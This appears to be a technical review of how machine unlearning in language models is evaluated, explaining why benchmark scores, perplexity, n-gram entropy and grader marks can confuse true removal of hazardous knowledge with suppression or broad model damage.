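# Coherence and activation norms as tests of whether unlearning removed a capability or damaged the model

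## Why a low score on the target does not show removal

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or capabilities and keeps the rest. It began as a response to privacy law. European data-protection rules let people demand the erasure of their data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to comply without retraining it from scratch. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) traces how the aims have since widened to include removing copyrighted books, toxic language, and knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

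An unlearning experiment starts with an original model and two collections of texts or questions. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. An unlearning method produces the unlearned model by adjusting the original model's weights (the numbers set during training), usually through a short extra round of training. Researchers then ask the unlearned model questions about the target and count the right answers. A low count could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, as intended, but it could also mean that the model can no longer form a sentence, or that it still holds the knowledge but no longer shows it in its answers.

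### What the benchmarks measure

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used target, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and limited them to knowledge adjacent to the dangerous material, namely precursors, neighbouring topics and single components. The retain set is general encyclopedia text. The forget set contains research papers behind the questions for biology and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity, but not the questions themselves, so forgetting has to generalize to text the method never processed.

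Researchers commonly use MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to check what the model kept. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected its 15,908 four-option questions, which cover 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020).

Blind guessing among four options scores about 25%. On both benchmarks, the standard scoring program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token (a word or a piece of one) and counts the most likely letter as the answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it gets an answer recorded for every question even if its writing would be nonsense. A model that has lost only the target topic and a model that has lost everything therefore both score near 25% on that topic. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the three smaller GPT-3 models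 of 2020 at between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, and none of them had undergone unlearning. A score far below 25% wouldn't show removal either, since a model can miss the right option that reliably only if it still has some information about which option is right.

Multiple-choice scores can also hide damage to a model's other abilities. Li and colleagues tested several methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which started at 63.7% on the WMDP biology questions, 58.1% on MMLU and 7.33 on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation. SCRUB, an older method, reduced the MT-Bench score to 1.43, even though its scores of 43.8% on biology and 51.2% on MMLU suggested partial success with moderate damage. Their own method, RMU, reached 31.2% on biology with 57.1% on MMLU and 7.10 on MT-Bench. Those scores rule out a general collapse, but they don't show whether RMU removed the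 biology knowledge.

### How the methods change a model

The oldest approach for language models is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) defended the method, arguing that it needs only examples of unwanted text and that large models have enough capacity to withstand such a crude operation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that large models often do not withstand it. Gradient ascent keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has forgotten an example. General ability soon drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish, which they named catastrophic collapse.

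Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit changes to the model's other behaviour. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead multiplies the gradient-ascent step by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where *r* is the model's current probability of giving a forget-set answer divided by the original model's probability, and β is a positive setting. This factor starts at one and approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the steps shrink. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

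Other methods act on the model's internal activations. A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, called the residual stream. This list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each of the model's layers, often a few dozen, takes this arrow as input and adds another arrow at its tip. After the last layer, the model converts the final arrow into probabilities for the next token.

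The arrow has a direction and a length. Its length at a given layer and token, called the activation norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, the two-number arrows (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have length 5 but are at right angles to each other. Two models can therefore have the same activation norm even when their activations point in completely different directions.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that, on forget-set text, the activation vector at one chosen layer moves towards a fixed random direction and grows longer, while on retain-set text it stays where it was in the original model. Representation Noising (RepNoise) works in a related way, but *Representation Noising* (2024) presents it as a defence against people who fine-tune a released model for harmful use. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large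 Language Models* (2026), lists RepNoise's three training goals as weaker generation of harmful text, unchanged ability on harmless tasks, and activations on harmful text that resemble random noise.

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) use Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) to train the model to continue a text on the target as a novice would rather than as an expert would. They treat fluent output on the target as a separate goal, and ELM does not prescribe particular activations.

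Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by their intended effect. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, while methods that redirect activations, such as RMU, are meant only to keep it out of the output. But the survey also collects findings that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression in practice, so a method's design does not establish what it did to a given model.

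### Four causes of a score at chance

Broad damage is loss of ability on prompts unrelated to the target. Running gradient ascent for too long causes it, and so does careless editing. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, compared edits to different groups of modules. Editing randomly chosen modules cut correctness to 0.7 on both the forget set and the retain set. Editing the modules that ranked highest in the study's own analysis left correctness at 50.0 on the forget set and 76.8 on the retain set. The randomly edited model would therefore rank first on forget scores alone, despite its broad damage.

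In topic-triggered disruption, output breaks down only when the prompt touches the target. Li and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that force an answer to attack a model treated with RMU. The model still produced gibberish after 2,500 search steps, while the untreated model gave the answer in fewer than 50. This shows some resistance, but they concede that a method that edits only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also classify RMU as obfuscation, because it makes a model uninformative on certain inputs without making it behave like a model that never saw the data.

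Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but keeps it from reaching the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives an information-theoretic argument that this is easy to do. It divides the model into a backbone, which computes the hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. If the decoder is insensitive to a fact, the output can carry very little trace of it. How much of the fact remains in the hidden representations depends only on the backbone, and the paper derives a positive lower bound on that amount for existing methods. The argument does not rule out removal by a method that changes the backbone thoroughly enough.

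A suppressed model may not even score low on multiple choice. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, while its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only went from 49.32% to 48.01%. The model had learned to refuse but could still pick the right option. On another model, Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score fell substantially, but so did MMLU, so broad damage could explain part of the drop.

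Removal means the knowledge is no longer in the weights in a usable form. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, ranks removal highest, above suppression and above an intermediate level where internal representations have weakened but partial recovery may still be possible. The survey calls removal in large models an open problem.

The table lists the observations expected under each cause. Cells with the same letter contain the same prediction, so an observation that matches them does not show which of their causes is responsible.

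| Cause of the low score | Unrelated prompts | Targeted prompts | Activation norms, against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad damage | Errors or incoherent text | Incoherent text (A) | Changed on all prompts |
| Topic-triggered disruption | Normal answers (B) | Incoherent text (A) | Changed on targeted prompts, close to the original elsewhere |
| Suppression | Normal answers (B) | Fluent refusal, evasion or wrong answer (C) | Ordinary on all prompts (D) |
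| Removal | Normal answers (B) | Fluent text without the knowledge (C) | Ordinary on all prompts (D) |

Testing the model on unrelated prompts can reveal broad damage but can't distinguish between the other causes of a low score. If the model produces incoherent text on the target, there are two possible causes, and results on unrelated prompts show which one applies. Suppression and removal produce the same results on all of these tests. To tell them apart, researchers need a recovery test, which makes a small intervention on the unlearned model and checks whether the lost performance comes back.

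The table's entries describe tendencies. A method can both suppress the target and do slight damage everywhere. Side effects can also fit neither prompt column. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) finds that they concentrate on examples close to the forget set in the model's internal representations. The norm column is the least reliable, because an edit may change an activation vector's direction without changing its length. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which investigates when forgetting is reversible, compares the structure of activations instead.

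### The retrained model and why it is usually missing

The ideal standard for removal is a model retrained from the start without the forget data. Triantafillou and colleagues give the usual formal definition. For every set of possible weights, the probability that unlearning produces weights in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two procedures exchanged. When ε and δ are small, the procedures are hard to tell apart. The definition uses probabilities because training is random. Two runs on the same data end in slightly different models if they use different starting weights or a different order of examples.

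Under this standard, the score to aim for is the retrained model's. That score can be above chance, because a retrained model may answer some forget-set questions correctly by generalising from related material it did see. Yoon and colleagues point out that a blanket refusal can push word-overlap scores against the correct answer towards zero, and so move the model away from the retrained one.

Small experiments can include a comparison with a retrained model. The benchmark TOFU uses biographies of 200 invented authors, which researchers teach to an existing model by fine-tuning, so "retraining" only means repeating the fine-tuning with some authors left out. Repeating the full training of a large model usually costs too much. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which more money would not solve: a fact or capability may come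 from records that nobody can identify. Researchers who work on somebody else's pretrained model may not even know whether its training data included their forget set.

Even with unlimited computing power to retrain a model, developers would have to decide which data to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two different problems. They call the first, undoing the influence of the given examples (the forget set), "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for the second, removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Untraining calls for a model retrained without the forget set, while unlearning calls for one retrained without any example of the concept. For example, if a training set contains many circles and only a few are in the forget set, a model retrained without those few still recognises circles.

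WMDP concerns the second problem. A model retrained without the collected biology papers could learn much of the same virology from other papers and textbooks, so perfect untraining might barely change the WMDP score. Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction but swap the names. They argue that "machine unlearning" should mean deleting specified data, and that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability.

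Something close to the second reference exists for the biology part of WMDP. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some after filtering out text on dual-use biology. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, whereas a few hundred steps can undo existing safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues offer the models as a test-bed for unlearning research. The models are only an approximate reference, because the filters erred on the side of removing too much and took out some harmless documents. The unfiltered model also scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology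 questions, so only about 25 points separate a model trained on the full data from chance.

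## How fluency is scored and where the scores mislead

Fluency means how well formed a text is as language, whether or not it is true or relevant. Every fluency score is based on text that the unlearned model wrote in response to prompts. Some scores measure how predictable that text is, some measure how much it varies, and others are grades from a second language model. A bad score suggests that the output has broken down on those prompts, but a broken model can also get a good score.

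### Perplexity and reverse perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The model processes the text from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *T* tokens, *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a paper on scoring transmitted messages, gives the formula

PPL = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁) )

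where the sum runs over all the tokens. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) defines the same quantity in words, as one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.1, the perplexity is 10, the same as for a blind choice among ten equally likely tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text in which the model predicts every token with certainty. Researchers usually take a lower value to mean more fluent text.

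A perplexity score depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The simplest option is to measure a model's perplexity on its own text, but a model mostly writes tokens that it gives high probability, so its output tends to score well. Suppose unlearning has trained a model to follow any mention of a virus with meaningless tokens, each at probability 0.9. The model's perplexity on that nonsense would be 1/0.9, or about 1.1, close to the best possible value of 1.

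Reverse perplexity (R-PPL) avoids this by taking the probabilities from a second model that has not undergone unlearning. To test ELM, Gandikota and colleagues gave the unlearned model questions from WMDP, let it write replies of up to 500 tokens, and computed the perplexity of each reply under Llama-3.1-8B. Because the questions come from the target topic, their R-PPL measures fluency on that topic, not in general.

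An earlier paper, *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used the original model as the second model. This is convenient, but the original and unlearned models behave alike in most ways. The paper's numbers are also hard to compare with those in other papers. It reports 0.799 for the original Llama 2 on one set of prompts, but perplexity cannot be below 1. The figure may be the logarithm of a perplexity, in which case the perplexity would be about 2.2.

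### N-gram entropy and a worked example

Entropy scores need no second model. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so a bigram is a pair and a trigram is a run of three. The entropy of a text's n-grams is

*H* = −Σ *f*(*k*) log₂ *f*(*k*)

where *f*(*k*) is the share of the text's n-grams that are equal to *k*, and the sum runs over all the different n-grams. If every n-gram is the same, the entropy is 0. If there are *N* n-grams and all of them differ, it is log₂ *N* bits, the maximum. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, take a weighted average of the bigram and trigram entropies and call the result "Fluency", with higher values counting as better.

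A five-word text has four bigrams, few enough to work through by hand. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity every token in a text has the same probability.

| Text | Bigram entropy | Probability of each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| virus virus virus virus virus | 0 bits | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| viruses need cells to multiply | 2 bits | 0.2 | 5 |
| to viruses multiply cells need | 2 bits | 0.001 | 1,000 |

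In the first text, all four bigrams are "virus virus", so *f* = 1 and the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. In the second, each of the four bigrams occurs once, so *f* = 1/4 for each and the entropy is −4 × (1/4) × log₂ (1/4) = 2 bits. Shuffling the second text's words produces four new bigrams, again all different, so the entropy is still 2 bits.

Entropy detects repetition but cannot distinguish a sentence from word salad (real words in an order that makes no sense). Perplexity is very high for word salad, but it can be lower, and so better, for one repeated word than for a proper sentence.

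Some unlearning papers measure diversity as well as perplexity, because perplexity can mislead when the output is repetitive. *Large Language Model Unlearning* defines diversity as the share of tokens in a text that are unique, and labels perplexity "not meaningful" when more than 80% of the output is one repeated character. Gradient ascent on the small model OPT-1.3B cut diversity on harmful prompts from 0.787 to 0.118, and the paper gave the resulting perplexity that label. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats perplexity as valid only when diversity is not extremely low.

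Both safeguards miss some incoherent output. The 80% rule does not catch a model that repeats a whole phrase, since no single character makes up most of the text. Word salad can score high on diversity, as it can on entropy, because its words vary. On Llama 2, gradient ascent raised diversity on harmful prompts from 0.355 to 0.953, even though the paper describes its unlearned models' outputs on such prompts as mostly whitespace or nonsensical strings.

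### Why longer texts score better

The example above gave every repeated "virus" a probability of 0.9, but the first one would be much harder to predict. If it has probability 0.001 and the other four have 0.9, the perplexity of the five-word text is 4.3. If the repetition continues to 500 words, the first word has much less effect on the average log probability, and the perplexity drops to 1.13 even though the text is no better as language.

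In experiments for *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) confirmed that short texts tended to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that repeated passages lowered perplexity without improving the text. Punctuation alone could also change the value considerably. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a short, meaningful Chinese sentence with a perplexity of 17.21. Adding a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity of the whole text to 5.85.

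Unlearning can change the length of a model's outputs. A model that has learned to refuse may stop after one sentence, while one stuck in a loop may run to the token limit. Comparing the two by perplexity favors the looping model because its output is longer, regardless of the content.

Entropy also tends to be higher for long texts, because log₂ *N* grows with the number of n-grams. In Wang, Jing and colleagues' results for Llama 2, most scores lie between 3.5 and 5 on TOFU, where answers are full sentences, and between 0.1 and 1.0 on ZsRE, a collection of factual questions with short answers. This gap reflects the length of the answers rather than the fluency of the models. A two-word answer has only one bigram, so its bigram entropy is 0 however good it is.

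On the ZsRE forget set, the paper's own method, PERMU, scores 1.00 while the other methods score about 0.5, and the paper presents this as a nearly twofold advantage in fluency. But an answer of three different words has a bigram entropy of 1 bit, and an answer of four has 1.58 bits, so answers that are on average about one word longer could produce the same gap.

The paper's sample outputs show how length can outweigh repetition in the entropy score. Asked for the first book by an invented author, Hina Ameen, the model treated with gradient ascent gives an 18-word answer that circles back to the phrase "Hina Ameer's maiden book is", and the paper marks it as repetitive. PERMU's answer is a clean ten-word sentence with a made-up title. Ignoring punctuation, the repetitive answer has a bigram entropy of 3.22 bits and the clean one 3.17. For trigrams the figures are 3.38 and 3.00. The repetitive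 answer scores higher on both because it is long enough to contain more distinct word sequences. Averages over the whole dataset also hide the problem. Gradient ascent averages 4.31 on TOFU, within the range of 3.73 to 4.37 for the other existing methods.

Cutting all outputs to the same number of words before scoring would remove most of the effect of length on n-gram entropy. It can't help with answers of only two or three words, for which n-gram entropy is close to useless.

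### A damaged model that scores as more fluent

The ELM results include a case where R-PPL moves in the wrong direction. Gandikota and colleagues applied RMU, RepNoise and ELM to several models. The table gives R-PPL on WMDP questions for four of these models, with MMLU accuracy in per cent in brackets.

| Model | Original | RMU | RepNoise | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 (58.5) | 24.8 (57.5) | 25.0 (53.3) | 10.9 (56.6) |
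| Mistral-7B | 10.5 (59.7) | 29.9 (27.1) | 26.7 (55.0) | 15.3 (55.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.1 (62.1) | 4.1 (40.1) | 4.9 (54.2) | 4.5 (57.2) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 (63.7) | 3.0 (56.5) | 3.5 (60.1) | 7.4 (61.6) |

R-PPL works as intended on Zephyr-7B. RMU raises it from 6.0 to 24.8 while MMLU falls by only one point, which fits topic-triggered disruption. On Mistral-7B, RMU does broad damage, reducing MMLU to 27.1%, barely above chance. R-PPL rises to 29.9, so the broken model also scores badly on fluency.

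On Llama-3-8B, RMU also did broad damage, cutting MMLU from 62.1% to 40.1%, but R-PPL fell from 9.1 to 4.1. By this measure, the damaged model writes more fluently than the original, as do the RepNoise and ELM versions. Gandikota and colleagues cite ELM's lower R-PPL as evidence that it produces more fluent text than RMU and RepNoise. Their results support this on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, but RMU has the lowest R-PPL on both Llama models.

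Repetition could explain the drop, though the paper does not test this. If 38% of the tokens were in repeated loops, the second model gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.9, and the rest were as predictable as the original model's text, the perplexity would be 9.1^0.62 × 1.11^0.38, or about 4.1, which is the reported value.

Outputs from related experiments give this explanation some support. One variant of ELM on Zephyr-7B answered a question about viruses with a numbered list that repeated the non-word "crefactor", yet its R-PPL of 9.54 was better than the full method's 11.0. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger disaster. When they asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the model repeated "Answer" over and over.

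A sample in *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. The paper applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, a much closer relative of the model in question. The resulting model continued a sentence about viral replication with a jumble of short words such as "is", "in" and "being". The jumble repeats words but not in a fixed order, so it would probably be harder for a second model to predict than a loop. The outputs that produced the 4.1 may also contain no loops. Unlearning could instead have led the model to write highly predictable, grammatical stock phrases. The n-gram entropy of the same outputs would help show whether they contain loops, since loops would lower it sharply.

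The choice of second model may be another cause. Gandikota and colleagues call Llama-3.1-8B a "totally different" model, but it belongs to the same family as the Llama 3 models they tested, and text from one model tends to be predictable to a related one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the original Llama-3-8B is just as closely related and still scored 9.1, worse than Zephyr-7B's 6.0.

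A different type of second model might score loops less favorably. *How Toxic Can You Get?* uses a 5-gram model, which estimates each word's probability from the four words before it, based on counts from a large collection of novels. A transformer that has processed ten copies of a phrase will usually assign a high probability to an eleventh. The 5-gram model's counts are fixed, so a phrase that is rare in novels gets the same low probability each time it repeats. However, because the model uses only the previous four words, it cannot detect when a text drifts from one subject to another.

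R-PPL also varies widely between unaltered models, from 2.8 for Llama-3-70B to 10.5 for Mistral-7B among those that Gandikota and colleagues tested. ELM's score of 7.4 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is better than the original Mistral-7B's, but it is twice the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's. A model's R-PPL after unlearning therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's R-PPL before unlearning.

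*How Toxic Can You Get?* treats perplexity as a good sign of fluency when it is both low and close to that of human text, so lower is not always better. For unlearning, the original model's answers to the same prompts can serve as the reference instead of human text. A fall in perplexity from 9.1 to 4.1 is then a reason to read the outputs, as a rise to 24.8 would be.

### Gibberish labels and grades from a language model

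Researchers can also ask a language model to judge the text directly. A gibberish classifier gives a yes-or-no label, and a grader gives a score on a scale. Either can in principle detect both loops and word salad, but whether it does depends on its instructions.

A gibberish rate means little without its definition, because studies use the word differently. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue systems, uses Gemini-2.5-Flash to label each minute of a transcript. It defines gibberish as largely uninterpretable English, such as word salad or broken fragments of words. Repetition, off-topic replies and factual errors do not count on their own, so a system that said the same sentence for a whole minute could pass. Peleg and colleagues use the word more loosely for unlearned models, and the answers they print as examples of gibberish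 and harmful invention include one that ends by repeating "2007".

The speech study also measures predictive entropy, which has the same formula as n-gram entropy, up to the base of the logarithm, but uses the model's own probabilities for the next token. It measures how uncertain the model is while writing rather than how varied the finished text is. Because some companies do not release these probabilities, the study uses predictive entropy only to investigate mechanisms and relies on the gibberish labels to compare systems.

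Ashuach and colleagues use fluency grades to evaluate CRISP, their own unlearning method. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 100 sentence openings for biology, such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking", and 100 for cybersecurity. Each unlearned model continued every opening for up to 50 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the continuation's fluency as 0, 1 or 2. The grading prompt lists incomprehensible and repetitive text as examples of a 0, which covers both failures in the worked example. It excludes relevance and completeness from the criteria.

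The original models averaged only 1.05 to 1.27 out of 2. Part of the reason may be that Ashuach and colleagues generated the continuations with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Once a phrase has appeared, repeating it often becomes the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding has no randomness to break the loop. The sample from the original Llama-3.1-8B mentions the host cell's "machinery" again in its second sentence, which breaks off unfinished.

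Sampling, the main alternative, draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. It escapes some loops, but it occasionally picks an improbable token, which raises perplexity. Changing the decoding method can therefore change every score in this section even when the model stays the same. In defining R-PPL, Gandikota and colleagues specify the length limit and the second model but not the decoding method, which makes their figures harder to reproduce. A fair comparison uses the same decoding method and length limit for the original and unlearned models.

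The grades and R-PPL give different fluency rankings for the unlearning methods. On the biology openings with Llama-3.1-8B, the original model scored 1.24, CRISP 0.77, RMU 0.56 and ELM 0.25. On Zephyr-7B, ELM had a much better R-PPL than RMU. The settings may explain some of the difference, since Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each method and did not use fluency to choose among them. On the cybersecurity openings, however, ELM scored higher than RMU (0.99 against 0.68).

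The kind of text ELM produces may also affect its scores. In the sample for Llama-3.1-8B, the ELM version outputs a statement that it will not discuss viral replication, then repeats it word for word. The grading prompt penalizes this repetition, whereas it would improve the perplexity score.

The choice of fluency score can determine which method ranks first overall. Ashuach and colleagues combine five measures, each on a scale of 0 to 100, using the harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. ELM's fluency grade of 0.25 becomes 12.5 on that scale, and its overall score for biology on Llama-3.1-8B is 33.9, against 60.1 for CRISP. With CRISP's fluency grade and its own other results, ELM would have scored 53.6 overall. About three quarters of the gap therefore comes from one model's fluency grades on a three-point scale.

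A grader can also compare two texts instead of marking one. Peleg and colleagues have a judge model compare the original and unlearned models' answers to 100 general instructions. The original model serves as the baseline, so its weaknesses do not count against the unlearning method. They also calculate bigram and trigram entropy on 500 such instructions, but they report it as a measure of repetitiveness, which is a more accurate name for it than fluency.

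### Fluent text that does not answer the question

A reply can get a high fluency score without having any connection to the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues print an ELM model's reply to a question about why researchers would copy the genes of a dangerous virus strain. The model introduces a page of funny quotations, then lists sayings it attributes to Einstein, Churchill and others. The sentences are mostly well formed, and because R-PPL covers only the reply, the change of subject is penalized only in the first few words. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text, though basically fluent, sometimes lacks semantic coherence.

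A fully coherent answer is relevant to the prompt and consistent with itself, as well as fluent. One way to get closer to measuring this is to include the prompt in the calculation. Chen and colleagues compute the second model's loss on the question alone and then on the question and answer together. An answer that ignores the question should then be less probable than one that follows from it. The penalty for ignoring the question is likely to be small for a long answer, because after the first sentence or two the second model can predict the rest from the earlier part of the answer.

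Ashuach and colleagues measure this more directly by asking their grader for a second mark, from 0 to 2, for how strongly the text features the concept in question. They tell the grader to disregard grammar and logic, so a text can score well by mentioning the right things. RMU on Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.58 on this measure for biology, not far below the original model's 1.77, even though its fluency grade was less than half the original's. Neither mark shows whether a continuation makes sense as a response. The speech study comes closer, with one mark for whether the speech is fluent and makes sense and another for whether it responds appropriately to the other speaker, whose recent words the grader also receives.

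Text can pass all of these checks and still be false. Peleg and colleagues asked several unlearned models about a widely reported incident in the life of a real singer. The model treated with NPO gave a short, readable and relevant reply that named the wrong scandal. The researchers consider such inventions ethically and legally unacceptable, so they designed their method to produce refusals instead.

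## Testing for broad damage with unrelated and near-topic prompts

Removing a model's knowledge of viruses should not make it worse at European history. If its history answers get worse, the unlearning method has damaged something outside the target. Researchers therefore give unrelated prompts to both the original and the unlearned model and compare the results. A clear fall in the unlearned model's score shows broad damage, whatever its score on the target. A stable score is weaker evidence that the model is undamaged, because it depends on how the researchers grade the answers and how far the prompts are from the target.

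### Early evidence from normal prompts

*Large Language Model Unlearning* reported the problem in 2023, in an experiment that used gradient ascent to stop OPT-1.3B from answering harmful questions. After about 200 batches of examples, the loss on those questions had risen above 60, yet the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it replied with blank space or gibberish. By then it was also failing on harmless questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated "Answer" and a row of hash signs.

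Ordinary training on harmless text did not prevent the damage well. It worked better to add a penalty that grew as the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts moved away from the original model's. With this penalty, OPT-1.3B's answers to normal questions averaged −3.84 when scored by a reward model (a model trained to grade answers), compared with −3.60 for the original.

The paper also warns about a shortcut. If the forget set consists of questions and answers while the harmless training text comes from books, the model can learn to break down on any question without unlearning the topic. A damage test that used book passages would miss this, so unrelated prompts should have the same format as the targeted ones.

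Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tracked side effects during training. They used four methods, including NPO and GradDiff, to unlearn ten well-known concepts per model from Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. After each pass through the training data, they measured how many words and phrases the model's answers shared with its answers before unlearning. As the overlap fell on questions about the concept, it also fell on unrelated questions. It is unclear how much of the drop on unrelated questions was damage, since a correct answer in different words also reduces the overlap.

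### Multiple-choice scores can miss broken writing

Many studies check for broad damage with MMLU alone, although it can miss broken writing because the model never has to write.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, used several methods to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget some of the invented authors in TOFU, then tested each unlearned model in three ways. The first was MMLU. The second was a repetition score based on the bigram and trigram entropy of answers to general instructions, where a lower score means more repetition. The third was a win rate from a judge model that compared the unlearned model's answers with the original's, where 50 means the two are equally good.

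| Model | MMLU (%) | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.6 | 546 | 50.0 |
| RMU | 65.3 | 540 | 50.5 |
| JensUn | 65.3 | 236 | 11.0 |

JensUn is a method that replaces the usual losses with a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The JensUn and RMU models have the same MMLU score, but by the other two measures, the JensUn model writes far worse than the original, while the RMU model writes as well as it did before unlearning.

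JensUn does not always cause this collapse. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, the JensUn version of the smaller model Phi-3-Mini had a win rate of 46.5. NPO did worse there, with a win rate of 33.5, although MMLU fell only from 70.1% to 68.1% and the repetition score improved from 529 to 543. Neither MMLU nor the repetition score reflected the loss of quality. (The section on recovery tests describes another NPO model that passes MMLU but writes incoherent text.) A test for broad damage should therefore include written answers to unrelated prompts, compared with the original model's answers.

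### Safe questions close to the target

MMLU can also miss damage because it covers so many subjects. Few of them have much to do with virology or hacking, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of microbiology with little effect on the average score.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP to cover this gap. Its benchmark, WMDP++, adds near-topic questions, which are harmless but close in subject to the forget set. GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 categories per domain, then wrote four safe questions for each category, or 100 per domain. The new biology questions match WMDP's style and technical depth but ask about subjects such as molecular mechanisms, evolutionary history and diagnosis. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

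The table shows some of the biology results as percentages of correct answers. The "under attack" column gives the highest WMDP score across three attacks, which add text before a question to elicit knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP under attack | MMLU | School and college biology | Near-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
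| with RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| with ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| with NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| with RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| with ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| with NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowers scores by one point on MMLU and three points on MMLU's school and college biology questions, but by 51 points on the near-topic questions. Because there are only 100 near-topic questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The 51-point drop is far too large to be chance, but small differences between methods could be.

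The near-topic results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 was asked for PhD-level questions, yet the original models answer 98% and 100% of them correctly, compared with 72% and 75% for school and college biology. The correct options may contain clues, such as more detailed wording, that let a model choose them without knowing the biology. If so, part of the fall in accuracy reflects a lost ability to use such clues. That would still be a side effect of unlearning, but it would not show how much biology the model has lost.

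RMU's resistance to attack on Llama-3-8B may come from damage to the model. Its WMDP score rises only to 28.1% under attack, while SimNPO, a variant of NPO, starts at a similar 26.1% but reaches 60.1%. Diamant and colleagues take this as evidence that RMU unlearns much more robustly. But the RMU model also scores 26% on near-topic questions and 40.2% on MMLU, and an attack can extract little from a model that has lost its knowledge of biology in general. RMU on Zephyr-7B is better evidence of robustness, because its WMDP score stays at 36.4% under attack while its MMLU score is almost intact.

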